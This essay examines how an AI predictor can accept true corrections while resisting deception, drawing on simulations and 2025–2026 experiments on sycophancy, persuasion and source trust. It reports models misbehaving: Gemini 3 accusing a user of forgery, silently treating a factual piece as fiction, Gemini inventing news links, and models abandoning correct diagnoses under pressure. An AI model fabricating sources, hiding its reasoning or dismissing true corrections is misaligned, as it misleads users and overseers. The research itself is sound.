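With larger networks, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) found in *Knowledge through social networks* that the two methods differed surprisingly little in accuracy but clearly in polarisation. They counted a population as polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another was more than 99.9% sure that it was false. When agents were isolated, populations with fixed trust never polarised, but some that adjusted their trust did. Communication made polarisation more common for both kinds of agent, and more so in larger networks.

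All of these agents began with the same belief and followed the same rules. Some became certain of the truth and others of the falsehood only because they happened to receive different evidence. Even a single predictor that learned this way could be open to correction or closed to it, depending on which reports reached it first.

### Interpretive blindness

Trust can also rise too easily. *Interpretive Blindness* (Asher and Hunter, 2021) describes a learner that gets its information from a few sources and has no direct access to the facts. Believing what a source says raises the learner's trust in that source, which then strengthens the belief. In the paper's example, the learner starts with a probability of 0.6 that a source is trustworthy. Each new instalment of testimony has a probability of 0.8 if the source is trustworthy and 0.2 if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds that the source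 is trustworthy by four. Three instalments raise the probability to 0.86, 0.96 and then 0.99.

Asher and Hunter point out that this can happen even if later instalments only repeat earlier ones. A careful predictor would not count repetition as new evidence, so that part of the problem is avoidable. Asher and Hunter also assume that the learner expects a trustworthy source to cover everything important. Whatever the source leaves out then looks false, and as trust approaches 1, the probability the learner assigns to testimony from anyone else approaches 0. They call the result interpretive blindness, because the learner discounts contrary evidence before learning anything from it.

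Argument may not help such a learner. Asher and Hunter call testimony "argumentatively complete" if the people giving it can answer every objection, including objections to their own credibility. Suppose a supplier writes every week that its batches are clean and that any inspector who disagrees is working for a competitor. When the genuine inspector reports a problem with batch 12, the learner already has a reason to dismiss the report. If the inspector offers credentials, the supplier can explain in its next letter why they are worthless. Asher and Hunter prove that a critic has no winning strategy against a learner that accepts a source's attacks on its rivals and rejects any proposal it has an argument against.

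They propose dropping that last rule. Instead, the learner should discount any attack that would reduce a rival source's credibility to zero while the matter is still uncertain. In their example, the learner keeps 60% credence in one source and 40% in the other, so the critic can still persuade it. The new rule must apply early, before the learner has absorbed too much of the dominant testimony. It would also weaken honest warnings. If an operator tells the predictor that someone has stolen the supplier's account, the rule prevents the predictor from dismissing the thief's messages altogether.

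The proof assumes that the learner's only evidence is testimony. A predictor that also receives measurements can check the supplier's letters against them, as long as somebody measures the batches that the letters describe.

### Excuses, and Gemini 3's date

The psychologist Samuel Gershman's *How to Never Be Wrong* (2019) explains more generally how beliefs survive contrary evidence. People usually test a belief together with auxiliary hypotheses, which are background assumptions such as that the instruments work and the witnesses are honest. When the evidence contradicts the combination, Bayes' rule reduces confidence most in whichever part was less certain. The report on batch 12 contradicted the combined assumption that the batch was clean and the inspector was truthful. The probability of a clean batch fell only from 99% to 92%, while trust in the inspector collapsed.

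Keeping a well-supported belief and looking for another explanation of surprising evidence is often good reasoning. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune. But the same reasoning can protect a false belief. The Scientist AI's preference for short descriptions penalises elaborate explanations, but "this person is making things up" is short and can account for any number of statements.

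Google's Gemini 3 produced excuses of this kind in November 2025. The review *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reproduces an account by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to the model. Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. When he supplied articles and images, it accused him of generating them with AI. It claimed that real Wikipedia entries were fabricated and cited tiny details in thumbnail images as signs of forgery. Karpathy then realised he had not switched on the model's search tool. Once he did, Gemini 3 searched the web and accepted that the year was 2025.

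Karpathy had supplied every article and image, and a determined trickster would have forged as many as he needed. If he was tricking Gemini 3, ten articles were little better evidence than a single one, as the bottom row of the table shows. The search results would have been much harder for him to fake, because Gemini 3 chose the query and Karpathy did not supply the answer.

The episode doesn't show that a perfect reasoner would have resisted Karpathy, though. People use language models for months or years after the training data ends, so a well-calibrated model should predict that the present is later than anything in that data. Gemini 3 started with a bad prior and then defended it. Karpathy also suspected that he had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

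The problem persisted when the system prompt gave the right date. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the newsletter writer Alice Blair describes asking the released model to edit a factual piece about recent events in AI. In its summarised reasoning, the model treated the piece as fiction set in an imagined November 2025, but the edits it returned gave no hint of this. Another user, also cited in the review, found that Gemini often doubted the date while helping with code, and sometimes doubted its own search results. Blair suspected that training on too many artificial tests had taught the model to see tests everywhere. A reader commenting on *Gemini's hypothetical present* wondered whether the cause was training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. This is only a guess, but if it is right, making the model more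 robust to such attacks also made it somewhat harder to correct.

Earlier and later versions have had similar trouble. The forum post *Time craziness from the past* reports that in March 2025 a user sent Gemini 2.5 a screenshot of a phone showing the date, and the model called the date "hypothetical". In the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, another user describes persuading the model that the messages were coming from the future. It accepted the evidence but explained it by time travel, and went on believing that the year was 2024. In 2026 a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported, in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, that the model had invented links to news articles and then explained that it took 2026 to be in the future. The ordinary Gemini chatbot gave the same user current links. These are anecdotes about chatbots, which may not weigh their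 sources as a Bayesian predictor would, but they show how many true statements a suspicious system can explain away.

### Testing sources, or fixing trust in advance

One response is to judge a source only by its answers to questions whose answers are known, and ignore whether it agrees with the predictor on other questions. Hahn and colleagues call this an outcome-based strategy and compare it to trying a new pregnancy test on women whose results the manufacturer can later check. Suppose the new inspector first answers five yes-or-no questions about batches that a laboratory has already measured. A truth-teller gets all five right, while someone answering at random does so one time in 32 on average. Five correct answers therefore raise trust in the inspector from 0.8 to 0.992. If the inspector then reports that batch 12 is contaminated, the probability of contamination rises from 1% to 72%,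 and trust falls only to 0.72.

Test questions help a great deal if unreliable sources are careless, and much less if they are strategic. A liar can answer five test questions honestly and save the lie for batch 12. If the predictor has considered only truth-tellers and randomizers, it will give the lie a probability of 72%. If it considers instead that the other 20% of sources may be liars of this kind, it learns nothing from the five answers, and it again gives the inspector's true report a probability of only 4.8%. More test questions don't change this, because a patient liar answers them all honestly.

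Tests also need questions whose answers somebody knows for certain. Von Sydow and colleagues note that the strategy treats the final outcomes as completely reliable, which is how the Scientist AI treats factual observations. Hahn and colleagues add that many disputed claims concern single events, such as who killed President Kennedy, with no series of outcomes to check. An operator who corrects the predictor also claims to know something that it has got wrong, and a good score on questions that the predictor can already answer is only indirect evidence of that.

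Another reply is to fix trust for the length of an exchange, so that no statement can discredit its speaker. If trust in the inspector stayed at 0.8, the report on batch 12 would still raise the probability of contamination to only 8.3%, but the inspector's later statement about an unrelated matter could move the predictor from 50% to 90%. The simulations offer some support for this, since agents with fixed trust were about as accurate as agents that adjusted it, and they polarised less. The operators would have to choose the starting level carefully. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that Bayesian agents can diverge on the same evidence just because they started with different views of its source's reliability.

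Fixed trust also benefits a deceiver. Someone who has told the predictor ten absurd lies would keep the same influence over the eleventh question. Repetition is dangerous if the predictor treats each statement as new evidence. At a fixed trust of 0.8, each report of contamination multiplies the odds by nine, so three reports from one person would raise the probability from 1% to 88%, even if the batch was clean. The predictor can avoid this by counting repeated statements once, but then an honest operator gains nothing by repeating a correction. Fixed trust doesn't help when most of the testimony is false. When von Sydow and colleagues made the evidence right only a third of the time, both the agents with fixed trust and those that adjusted their trust moved steadily towards the false belief.

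## Experiments that test correction and deception in the same model

Researchers have also run controlled experiments in which they correct a language model on some questions and mislead it on others. Almost all of the models are chatbots, which developers train partly on human ratings. People tend to rate agreement highly, so this training makes chatbots more likely to accept what users tell them, an influence that a predictor without goals would lack. Chatbots also don't reliably follow Bayes' rule. The experiments can therefore show that correctability and robustness conflict in practice, and how badly, but not whether the conflict is unavoidable.

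Researchers usually ask a model a question and then push a different answer. They estimate C as the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when they push the right one, and R as the share of right answers that it keeps when they push a wrong one. Some results cover only false statements, so a model could score 100% by objecting to everything. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5.5, objected in 65.3% of their replies when a student or professor asked for search terms or papers about a false statement.

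### Frontier models in 2026

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested four frontier models on multiple-choice questions. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In half of the cases, the model had first answered wrongly and the prompt endorsed the correct option. In the other half, the model had answered correctly and the prompt endorsed a wrong option. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time, and Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates rose to 98% for Sonnet 5 and 27% for Opus 5.

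If these figures average the true and false suggestions equally, as the paper's chart does, Sonnet 5 must have adopted at least 96% of the credible sources' false suggestions, so its C + R is at most 1.04. By the same arithmetic, Opus 5's C + R could be as high as 1.54. Opus 5 may be good at telling true suggestions from false ones, or it may just tend to reject suggestions whether or not they are true.

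In the same study, instructions that warned the models against sycophancy lowered the influence of credible sources as well as that of users, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). The researchers also set 1,000 weights (about one in ten million) to zero in two small open models, using only examples of sycophancy to choose them. The models then accepted fewer true corrections from credible sources, but their reading, factual recall and coding were almost unaffected.

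### The same words for true and false claims

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured the two properties separately in 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered a question alone and then saw the answers of four other AI assistants, which all agreed with each other. The researchers scripted the assistants to use the same words whether they were right or wrong, so the wording did not reveal which they were. The table shows the average results on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, with no added instruction and with five different ones.

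| Added instruction | Robustness (%) | Correctability (%) | C + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 59.6 | 1.35 |
| Ignore how the others framed their answers | 80.0 | 53.8 | 1.34 |
| Be a confident, independent expert | 79.4 | 50.1 | 1.30 |
| Change only for a specific reason | 79.8 | 48.9 | 1.29 |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8 | 44.3 | 1.27 |
| Work through the question step by step first | 77.5 | 61.8 | 1.39 |

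The first four instructions all made the models more robust and less correctable, and none raised the sum of the two scores. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the third one themselves, hoping to improve both properties. It told the model not to follow the others just because they agreed, and to change its answer only if it could identify why they were right and it was wrong. This instruction raised robustness by 4.9 points and lowered correctability by 10.7 points.

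The bell-curve model of the criterion roughly predicts this result. If the instruction to reconsider had only made the criterion stricter, raising robustness from 74.9% to 82.8% should have lowered correctability to about 49%. It fell to 44%, so the models also became slightly worse at telling right from wrong.

Working through the question first was the only method that improved both averages, and the gain came from subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. In those subjects, robustness rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and correctability from 62.9% to 72.5%. In subjects that depend on recall, neither changed reliably. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, which weakens the evidence, though an independent rater who saw only their written criterion agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects. A derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't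 come from the other assistants. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the models could rarely complete a correct derivation, and reasoning first increased robustness but reduced correctability.

Without any added instruction, the models became easier to correct and easier to deceive as the questions became harder to check. Robustness fell from 74.9% on MMLU to 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. Correctability on the same benchmarks rose from 59.6% to 70.0% and then 94.3%.

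Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested four models of up to eight billion parameters and found a larger benefit from reasoning. The challenge was always "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which names no alternative, so the model had to find the right answer itself. When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens (word fragments) for its reply, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. Some of this gain may have little to do with the challenge, because the model gave its first answer without reasoning and could reason only after the challenge.

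Lee also worked out when such a challenge does more good than harm. If a model is right a share a of the time, corrects wrong answers at a rate c and abandons right ones at a rate k, the challenge changes its accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak,

so accuracy rises only if a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies that threshold was 76%, and the model started at 66%, so it gained. A predictor that was right 99% of the time would lose accuracy from indiscriminate challenges unless it corrected its errors at more than 99 times the rate at which it abandoned correct answers. Operators can avoid most of this damage by speaking up only when they have grounds to think the predictor is wrong.

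### Three turns of persuasion

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* introduced DuET-PD in 2025, a test that puts models under longer pressure. Its questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that covers professional subjects, and SALAD-Bench, whose multiple-choice questions concern safety. After the model's first answer, a simulated user argues for three turns, either for the correct option or for a plausible wrong one. Every message begins by asserting that this option is correct. In one version the user adds nothing else, and in each of six others the user also makes one kind of appeal, to evidence, logic, experts, institutions, positive emotions, or negative emotions. Another language model wrote most of these appeals, for both correct and wrong options.

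On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o accepted 85.32% of the corrections and gave up 51.08% of its correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, accepted 98.74% of the corrections and gave up 96.65% of its correct answers. If we count every abandoned answer as an adopted falsehood, then C + R is

GPT-4o: 0.8532 + (1 − 0.5108) ≈ 1.34

Llama-3.1-8B: 0.9874 + (1 − 0.9665) ≈ 1.02.

Llama-3.1-8B was therefore barely better than a predictor that ignores the evidence. It accepted almost anything after three turns, so its excellent record on corrections means very little. GPT-4o distinguished true from false to some extent but still gave up half its correct answers.

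A high sum does not necessarily show skill in judging testimony, because the model receives corrections on questions it got wrong and misleading messages on questions it got right. Suppose a model gives way whenever it is less than 80% sure of its answer, and that this covers 90% of its wrong answers and half of its right ones. It will score C = 0.9 and R = 0.5, a sum of 1.4, without examining any of the arguments, though giving way when unsure is a reasonable use of what it knows. The questions also differ between models. GPT-4o started with 55.85% of its answers right and Llama-3.1-8B with 37.38%. A larger share of Llama's right answers were probably lucky guesses, which it had little reason to defend.

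On the safety questions, GPT-4o became much more rigid. It kept 87.53% of its correct answers but accepted only 26.33% of the corrections, for a sum of 1.14. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.77. A sum below 1 means that a model is more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, and five of the seven open models in the study scored below 1 on these questions.

### Training on both kinds of persuasion

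*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* compares two ways of training a model not to give way too easily. Both use direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes it more likely to produce the preferred one. In the resist-only version, the preferred replies refute misleading arguments and keep the right answer. The balanced version adds examples in which the model accepts a correction. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. They also tried a simple prompt that told the model without this training to accept correct information and avoid being swayed by information that might be wrong.

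| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro: C (%) | R (%) | C + R | SALAD-Bench: C (%) | R (%) | C + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 98.74 | 3.35 | 1.02 | 71.65 | 5.84 | 0.77 |
| Cautious prompt | 98.60 | 5.23 | 1.04 | 87.34 | 18.95 | 1.06 |
| Resist-only training | 14.35 | 93.43 | 1.08 | 1.22 | 99.33 | 1.01 |
| Balanced training | 89.44 | 26.46 | 1.16 | 70.33 | 86.02 | 1.56 |

Resist-only training turned a model that accepted almost everything into one that accepted almost nothing. The sum of robustness and correctability hardly changed on MMLU-Pro and ended close to 1 on the safety questions. Balanced training did much better, especially on the safety questions, where robustness rose by 80 points and correctability fell by about one. Those questions may be easier to learn from because the right option is usually the harmless one, so the model could learn to accept arguments for harmless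 answers and reject the others. On MMLU-Pro, where no such shortcut exists, the model still abandoned almost three-quarters of its correct answers after balanced training. The correctability figure for the safety questions is also based on only about 50 wrong answers, because training raised the model's initial accuracy on that test to 88.98%.

Training only on true claims has the opposite problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model practised on arithmetic problems where the user always supplied the correct answer and the model confirmed it. Afterwards, the model also confirmed users' wrong answers.

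Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had already argued for training models both to accept and to resist persuasion. In their persuasion-balanced training, models argue with one another in dialogues that can branch in several ways. Preference optimisation then rewards a model for accepting persuasion in the branches where it should and resisting it elsewhere. They found that training for only one of these led to poor results on the other. Balanced training made models more resistant to misinformation and gave the best overall results on a test that mixed helpful and harmful persuasion. When a strong and a weak model debated a question before the training, their accuracy depended heavily on which model spoke first. The training made their accuracy higher and more stable.

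Balanced training doesn't always work, however. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on four sets of questions, using examples of resisting pressure, examples of updating on evidence, or both. On a fact-checking task, resistance training alone reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B yielded to pressure by 33 points, but it also reduced the rate at which evidence corrected the model by 54 points. Training on both kinds of example improved both behaviours in only nine of the sixteen combinations of model and task. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions about little-known people and things, yielding fell by 47 points and updating rose by 13.5. Qwen3-8B, which had been fairly firm before training, yielded more often afterwards on three of the four tasks.

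Ma and colleagues think that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence are hard to separate because they share internal mechanisms. On one task, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating. They also found that pressure and evidence move a model's activations in similar directions, but such similarity is weak evidence by itself. Lee made a related measurement on a different pair of directions, got equally high values after shuffling the labels, and withdrew the result. Lee's direct intervention on Qwen3-4B is more convincing. Adjusting the model's activations in one direction reduced its caving from 6.1% to zero when it had to answer at once, but also reduced its corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%.

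### The Chief of Medicine

Xiao and colleagues built a test called MED-STRESS from 800 medical questions to see whether models yield to pressure. They challenged nine models for three turns without giving them any new clinical evidence. GPT-4o gave up 16.2% of its correct diagnoses when the challenger only expressed doubt, and 58.1% when the challenger warned that the patient might die or that the doctor might lose a licence. It gave up 96.2% when the challenger claimed to be a senior physician and then the hospital's Chief of Medicine.

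The test counts every such retreat as a failure because the Chief of Medicine is always wrong. In a real hospital, a senior doctor's considered opinion is evidence, and a model that gave it no weight would ignore many good corrections. But GPT-4o could not verify the challenger's identity, and it deferred in 96% of the cases where the challenger was wrong. That rate is hard to defend under any plausible estimate of how often challengers are impostors or mistaken senior doctors.

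Xiao and colleagues prompted the models to change a diagnosis only for new clinical facts. With this prompt, GPT-4o kept 92.8% of its correct diagnoses, averaged over all kinds of pressure, up from 41.5%. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of another model, DeepSeek-R1, holding to correct diagnoses under pressure. To compare this resilience training with the two balanced methods, they gave the model valid clinical evidence on questions it had got wrong and applied pressure alone on questions it had got right.

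| Training | Corrections accepted | Overall score | Correct answers kept (implied) | Implied C + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 98.01% | 35.69% | about 14% | 1.12 |
| Persuasion-balanced | 78.43% | 68.38% | about 65% | 1.43 |
| Resilience | 59.69% | 90.00% | about 99% | 1.59 |

Xiao and colleagues don't say how they weighted the two tasks in the overall score. It can't be an equal average, because only 59.69% of corrections were accepted after resilience training, which would limit that average to 79.8%, below the reported score. The figures fit a score pooled over all 800 questions, of which the models initially answered about three-quarters correctly. The last two columns of the table are based on that assumption.

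A pooled score favors firmness because it is weighted as if three out of four challenged answers were right. Operators who challenge a predictor mostly when it is wrong would weight the tasks differently. Under the implied rates, persuasion-balanced training overtakes resilience training once about 65% of the challenged answers are wrong, and DuET-PD training overtakes both at a little over 70%. Resilience training still has the highest sum, so it did more than make the model firmer.

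DuET-PD training did much worse here than on DuET-PD's own safety questions, where the model kept 86% of its correct answers after training on the same kinds of questions and arguments. Robustness to one style of persuasion apparently doesn't always carry over to another, which is a problem for operators who can't foresee how a deceiver will argue.

### Better use of the evidence, or a higher limit

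An ideal reasoner could know or work out the answers to exam questions, so the limit on C + R in these tests is close to 2. The models score far below it. Prompts mostly raise one score while lowering the other, a trade-off caused by the models' own weaknesses, while reasoning and balanced training sometimes help the models use the available evidence better. None of these methods changes how much evidence there is. A predictor may have no way to check an operator's report that batch 12 is contaminated. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is SimpleQA, where C + R was only 1.12 and no method raised it by more than 0.02.

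Some of the apparent gains may also come from an obvious difference between the honest and the misleading messages. In the medical comparison, every correction carried clinical evidence and no misleading message did. Ma and colleagues also put supporting evidence into each correction, either as a reference note or as the user's own claim, while their misleading user only stated an opinion and asked whether the model was sure. A model can do well on both tests by following the rule "change your answer when someone supplies evidence". That rule works well against people who offer only confidence, but it doesn't protect the model from someone who attaches a forged laboratory report. Ma and colleagues explicitly leave false evidence outside their study.

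DuET-PD's misleading messages could cite made-up facts and statistics. When the user only asserted a claim, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together accepted 78.08% of corrections and gave up 32.21% of their correct answers. When the user argued from evidence, they accepted 85.78% and gave up 40.93%. C + R, the share of corrections accepted plus the share of correct answers kept, went from 1.46 to 1.45. The arguments made the models more likely to accept both true and false claims, but no better at telling them apart.

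## Whether language models weigh a claim by its source

A predictor that can't check a claim, or the evidence attached to it, can still consider who made it. Suppose one of four drug batches is contaminated on each of 100 occasions, and two people each say which one it is. An inspector is right 95 times, and someone who guesses is right 25 times. Together they make 120 true statements and 80 false ones. A predictor that adopts only the inspector's statements adopts 95 of the 120 true ones, so C is 0.79, and avoids 75 of the 80 false ones, so R is 0.94. The sum is 1.73. If the predictor ignores who is speaking and has no other evidence, the sum is 1.

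### Stated accuracy and the Bayesian answer

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* suggested the same wrong answer to four frontier models and changed only its source. The models followed credible sources more readily than users, and were particularly likely to follow a lookup tool that they had called themselves. When the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, the models followed it more often as the figure rose. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the professor's.

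The models responded in the right direction, but they may not have responded by the right amount. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared the size of the response with what Bayes' rule requires. They gave two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, four-option questions from MMLU. The prompt said that an independent predictor had chosen a certain option, that it was right with probability r, and that it otherwise picked one of the three incorrect options at random. They sampled at least 200 replies to each question with and without this hint, and measured how much more often the model chose the named option when given the hint.

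The correct response follows from the likelihood ratio. If the named option is right, the source names it with probability r. If the option is wrong, the source names it only by making an error, which has probability 1 − r, and then picking this option out of three, so the probability is (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first by the second gives

likelihood ratio = 3r/(1 − r).

Guo and colleagues work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by a number adds its logarithm to the log-odds, so the correct shift is log(3r/(1 − r)), whatever the model believed before. At r = 25% the source does no better than chance, so the shift is zero. Below 25% the source does worse than chance, so the option it names becomes less likely and the shift is negative.

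The table converts the average shifts back into multipliers of the odds. It also shows that a multiplier of L would be justified by an accuracy of L/(3 + L).

| Stated accuracy | Correct multiplier | Qwen's multiplier | Accuracy that would justify it | Gemma's multiplier | Accuracy that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 81% | 4.5 | 60% |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 83% | 4.9 | 62% |
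| 50% | 3 | 18 | 86% | 5.0 | 63% |
| 75% | 9 | 27 | 90% | 5.4 | 64% |
| 95% | 57 | 54 | 95% | 6.8 | 69% |
| 99% | 297 | 74 | 96% | 7.0 | 70% |

When a source no better than chance named an option, Qwen chose that option in 85% of its replies, up from 49% without the hint, as if the source were right 83% of the time. Gemma's share rose from 49% to 72%. Qwen gave a 95%-accurate source almost exactly the right weight, but probably by accident, since it responded to a 5% source nearly as strongly as to a 50% one. Both models gave the 99% source too little weight.

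The models could move away from an option when the prompt told them to. When the prompt said a professor thought the answer was *not* a particular option, the log-odds of that option fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to work out that a source with a very poor record is evidence against whatever it says.

In a larger experiment with 800 questions per model, the hint came from a professor, a friend or a dog. The average shift was about the same whether the model had initially chosen the suggested answer 10% or 90% of the time, which is how a reasoner with a fixed likelihood ratio would behave. But the ratios were far too high. Qwen's average shift would be correct for a professor who is right 94% of the time and a dog that is right 79% of the time. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" moved both models slightly towards the suggested answer.

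Warnings helped only partly. Guo and colleagues placed the professor's hint in an excerpt supposedly from a web page, and in Qwen it multiplied the odds by about 39. When they added a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on it, the hint still multiplied the odds by between 5 and 6. These are very small models, and larger ones may do better.

### Reliability figures are testimony too

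One objection to judging models against this formula is that the statement that a source is right 25% of the time is itself testimony, which a careful reader might doubt. Suppose a model gives the stated figure a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise assumes that the source is right 80% of the time. It then estimates that a source labelled 25% is right 52.5% of the time, which justifies a multiplier of 3.3 rather than 1. For a source labelled 99%, the multiplier falls from 297 to about 26. Doubt about the label therefore produces both errors in the table, too much weight for bad sources and too little for excellent ones.

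This could justify some of the flatness, but probably not all of it. It would explain Qwen's results only if the model ignored the labels almost completely and assumed that unknown sources are very accurate. In one reply, Qwen wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition," which suggests that it was not simply responding to a user who had quoted a dog as a joking way to suggest an answer. In other replies, the models treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction, which a predictor without goals should not do.

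The objection also shows why believing the labels would be dangerous. If a predictor accepted every stated accuracy, a forger could write on a false laboratory report that the laboratory is right 99% of the time. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found this kind of weakness in most models. They followed an answer nearly as often when a user merely said the lookup tool had returned it as when the tool really had.

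A track record is better evidence than a label, because the predictor can work out the source's accuracy from it. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) showed six models a log of two villagers' weekly river forecasts over twenty weeks, along with what the river did. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models gave new forecasts 15.5 to 41.1 points more credence, on a scale from 0 to 100, when they came from the better forecaster. The right difference is 40 points if the models start from even odds and take the records at face value. Qwen3.5-27B came close to this, while Llama-3.3-70B fell well short.

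Guan then had the same villagers explain local events, such as a summer fever that one villager blamed on goat pens. Five models still favoured the better forecaster by 18 to 30 points, but Llama did so by only 3. None of the six extended much of this trust to claims about spirits. Reliability on one kind of question is only partial evidence of reliability on another, and there is no formula for how far it should carry over. A predictor that carries over too little, as Llama perhaps did, will ignore good operators whenever they raise a new subject. The same objection partly applies to the log, since it also arrived in the prompt and a deceiver could have invented it. The predictor would need to get the outcomes from somewhere the deceiver doesn't control.

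### Misjudging a source, or ignoring the judgement

A model can learn the reputations of real sources in training, without labels in the prompt. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used 132 news sites that earlier researchers had rated for reliability. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Haiti in 1984. They then told the model that one of the sites had given the true figure multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and asked for its answer again. The experiment had nearly 670,000 trials.

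The models took almost no account of a site's reliability. When two sites' claims concerned the same question and had the same degree of error, the models changed their answer more for the more reliable site in 51% to 52% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Across all trials, the size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. These correlations would be low even for a good reasoner, because the size of a change also depends on the question's units and on how far the claim is from the first answer. The matched comparisons avoid that problem, and their results were still close to chance. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards accurate claims but no better at favouring reliable sites, though the newest model in the study was GPT-5, from 2025.

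This result could arise because a model misjudges which sites are reliable, or because it judges them well but doesn't use that judgement. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before updating. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the real scores, so they were fairly informative. The size of the models' updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.089 with the real scores. The 0.46 may overstate how much the models used their ratings, because they rated each site while considering its claim. An implausible claim may have lowered both the rating and the update, much as the new inspector's surprising report lowered trust in her.

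Asking for the rating raised the correlation between updates and real reliability to 0.089. Telling the models to combine the old belief and the new evidence in a Bayesian way also made them more sensitive to reliability, but they then abandoned more correct answers. More information about sources would help a model that doesn't know a site is unreliable, but a model that knows this and follows the site anyway needs different training or an explicit step that applies what it knows.

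### "Someone said" and plain fact

The Scientist AI's design relies on the difference between a communication act and a factual observation, which may have little effect on ordinary models. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested how much the corresponding difference in wording affects existing models. Each item described an everyday scene and a hypothesis about it, then added a sentence that made the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby would make that less likely. The models read the added sentence after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

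Jhang tested 15 configurations of models and settings, on 120 or 240 scenes each. When Jhang presented the sentence as learned, the models' probabilities moved in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. Presenting it as something someone said reduced the movement in 13 of the configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The average movement fell from 25.3 points to 19.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 18.6 to 16.6 for Qwen3-8B.

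Jhang makes no claim about how large the reduction should be, because the dataset gives only the direction of each update. But we can work out roughly what the models' behaviour implies. Let u be the probability of the new sentence beforehand and q its probability once someone has said it. If the remark matters only because the sentence may be true, it should produce

(q − u)/(1 − u)

of the movement that the plain fact would produce. GPT-6.1 Sol kept about 79% of the movement, so q must be at least 79%. By the same reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave an anonymous remark a probability of at least 89%. That may be sensible for remarks about festivals, which few people have reason to invent. A predictor that carried the same habit over to an anonymous message about batch 12 would be very easy to deceive.

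The reduction was also uneven. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, remarks that supported the hypothesis lost two-thirds of their effect, while remarks against it lost nothing. In GPT-6.1 Sol, remarks against the hypothesis lost more. The reported wording also made that model move in the wrong direction more often, in 11.7% of cases instead of 9.2%. General doubt about hearsay should weaken both kinds of remark without reversing them. Contextualized records would give a predictor more information than "someone" does, but these results suggest that rewriting a claim as a communication act won't produce the right amount of scepticism by itself, and that the predictor will have to learn it in training.

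### The same probability, held more or less firmly

Suppose two predictors each give the next batch a 1% chance of contamination. The first has seen one contaminated batch in 100, and the second has seen 100 in 10,000. Inspectors then find five contaminated batches among the next 50. If both predictors use the overall proportion, the first raises its estimate to 4% and the second to 1.04%. Although both started at 1%, the new evidence had a much higher likelihood ratio for the first predictor because it had less data on how often batches are contaminated.

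Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish a belief's content, which is the current answer, from its weight, which is how strongly it resists change. They measure weight in observations. For example, a model might see evidence about a biased coin and then 16 new tosses. If its prediction now depends four times as strongly on the old proportion of heads as on the proportion in the new tosses, the old belief is worth 64 tosses. An ideal reasoner gives a belief based on 64 tosses a weight of 64, whether it saw each toss or only the totals.

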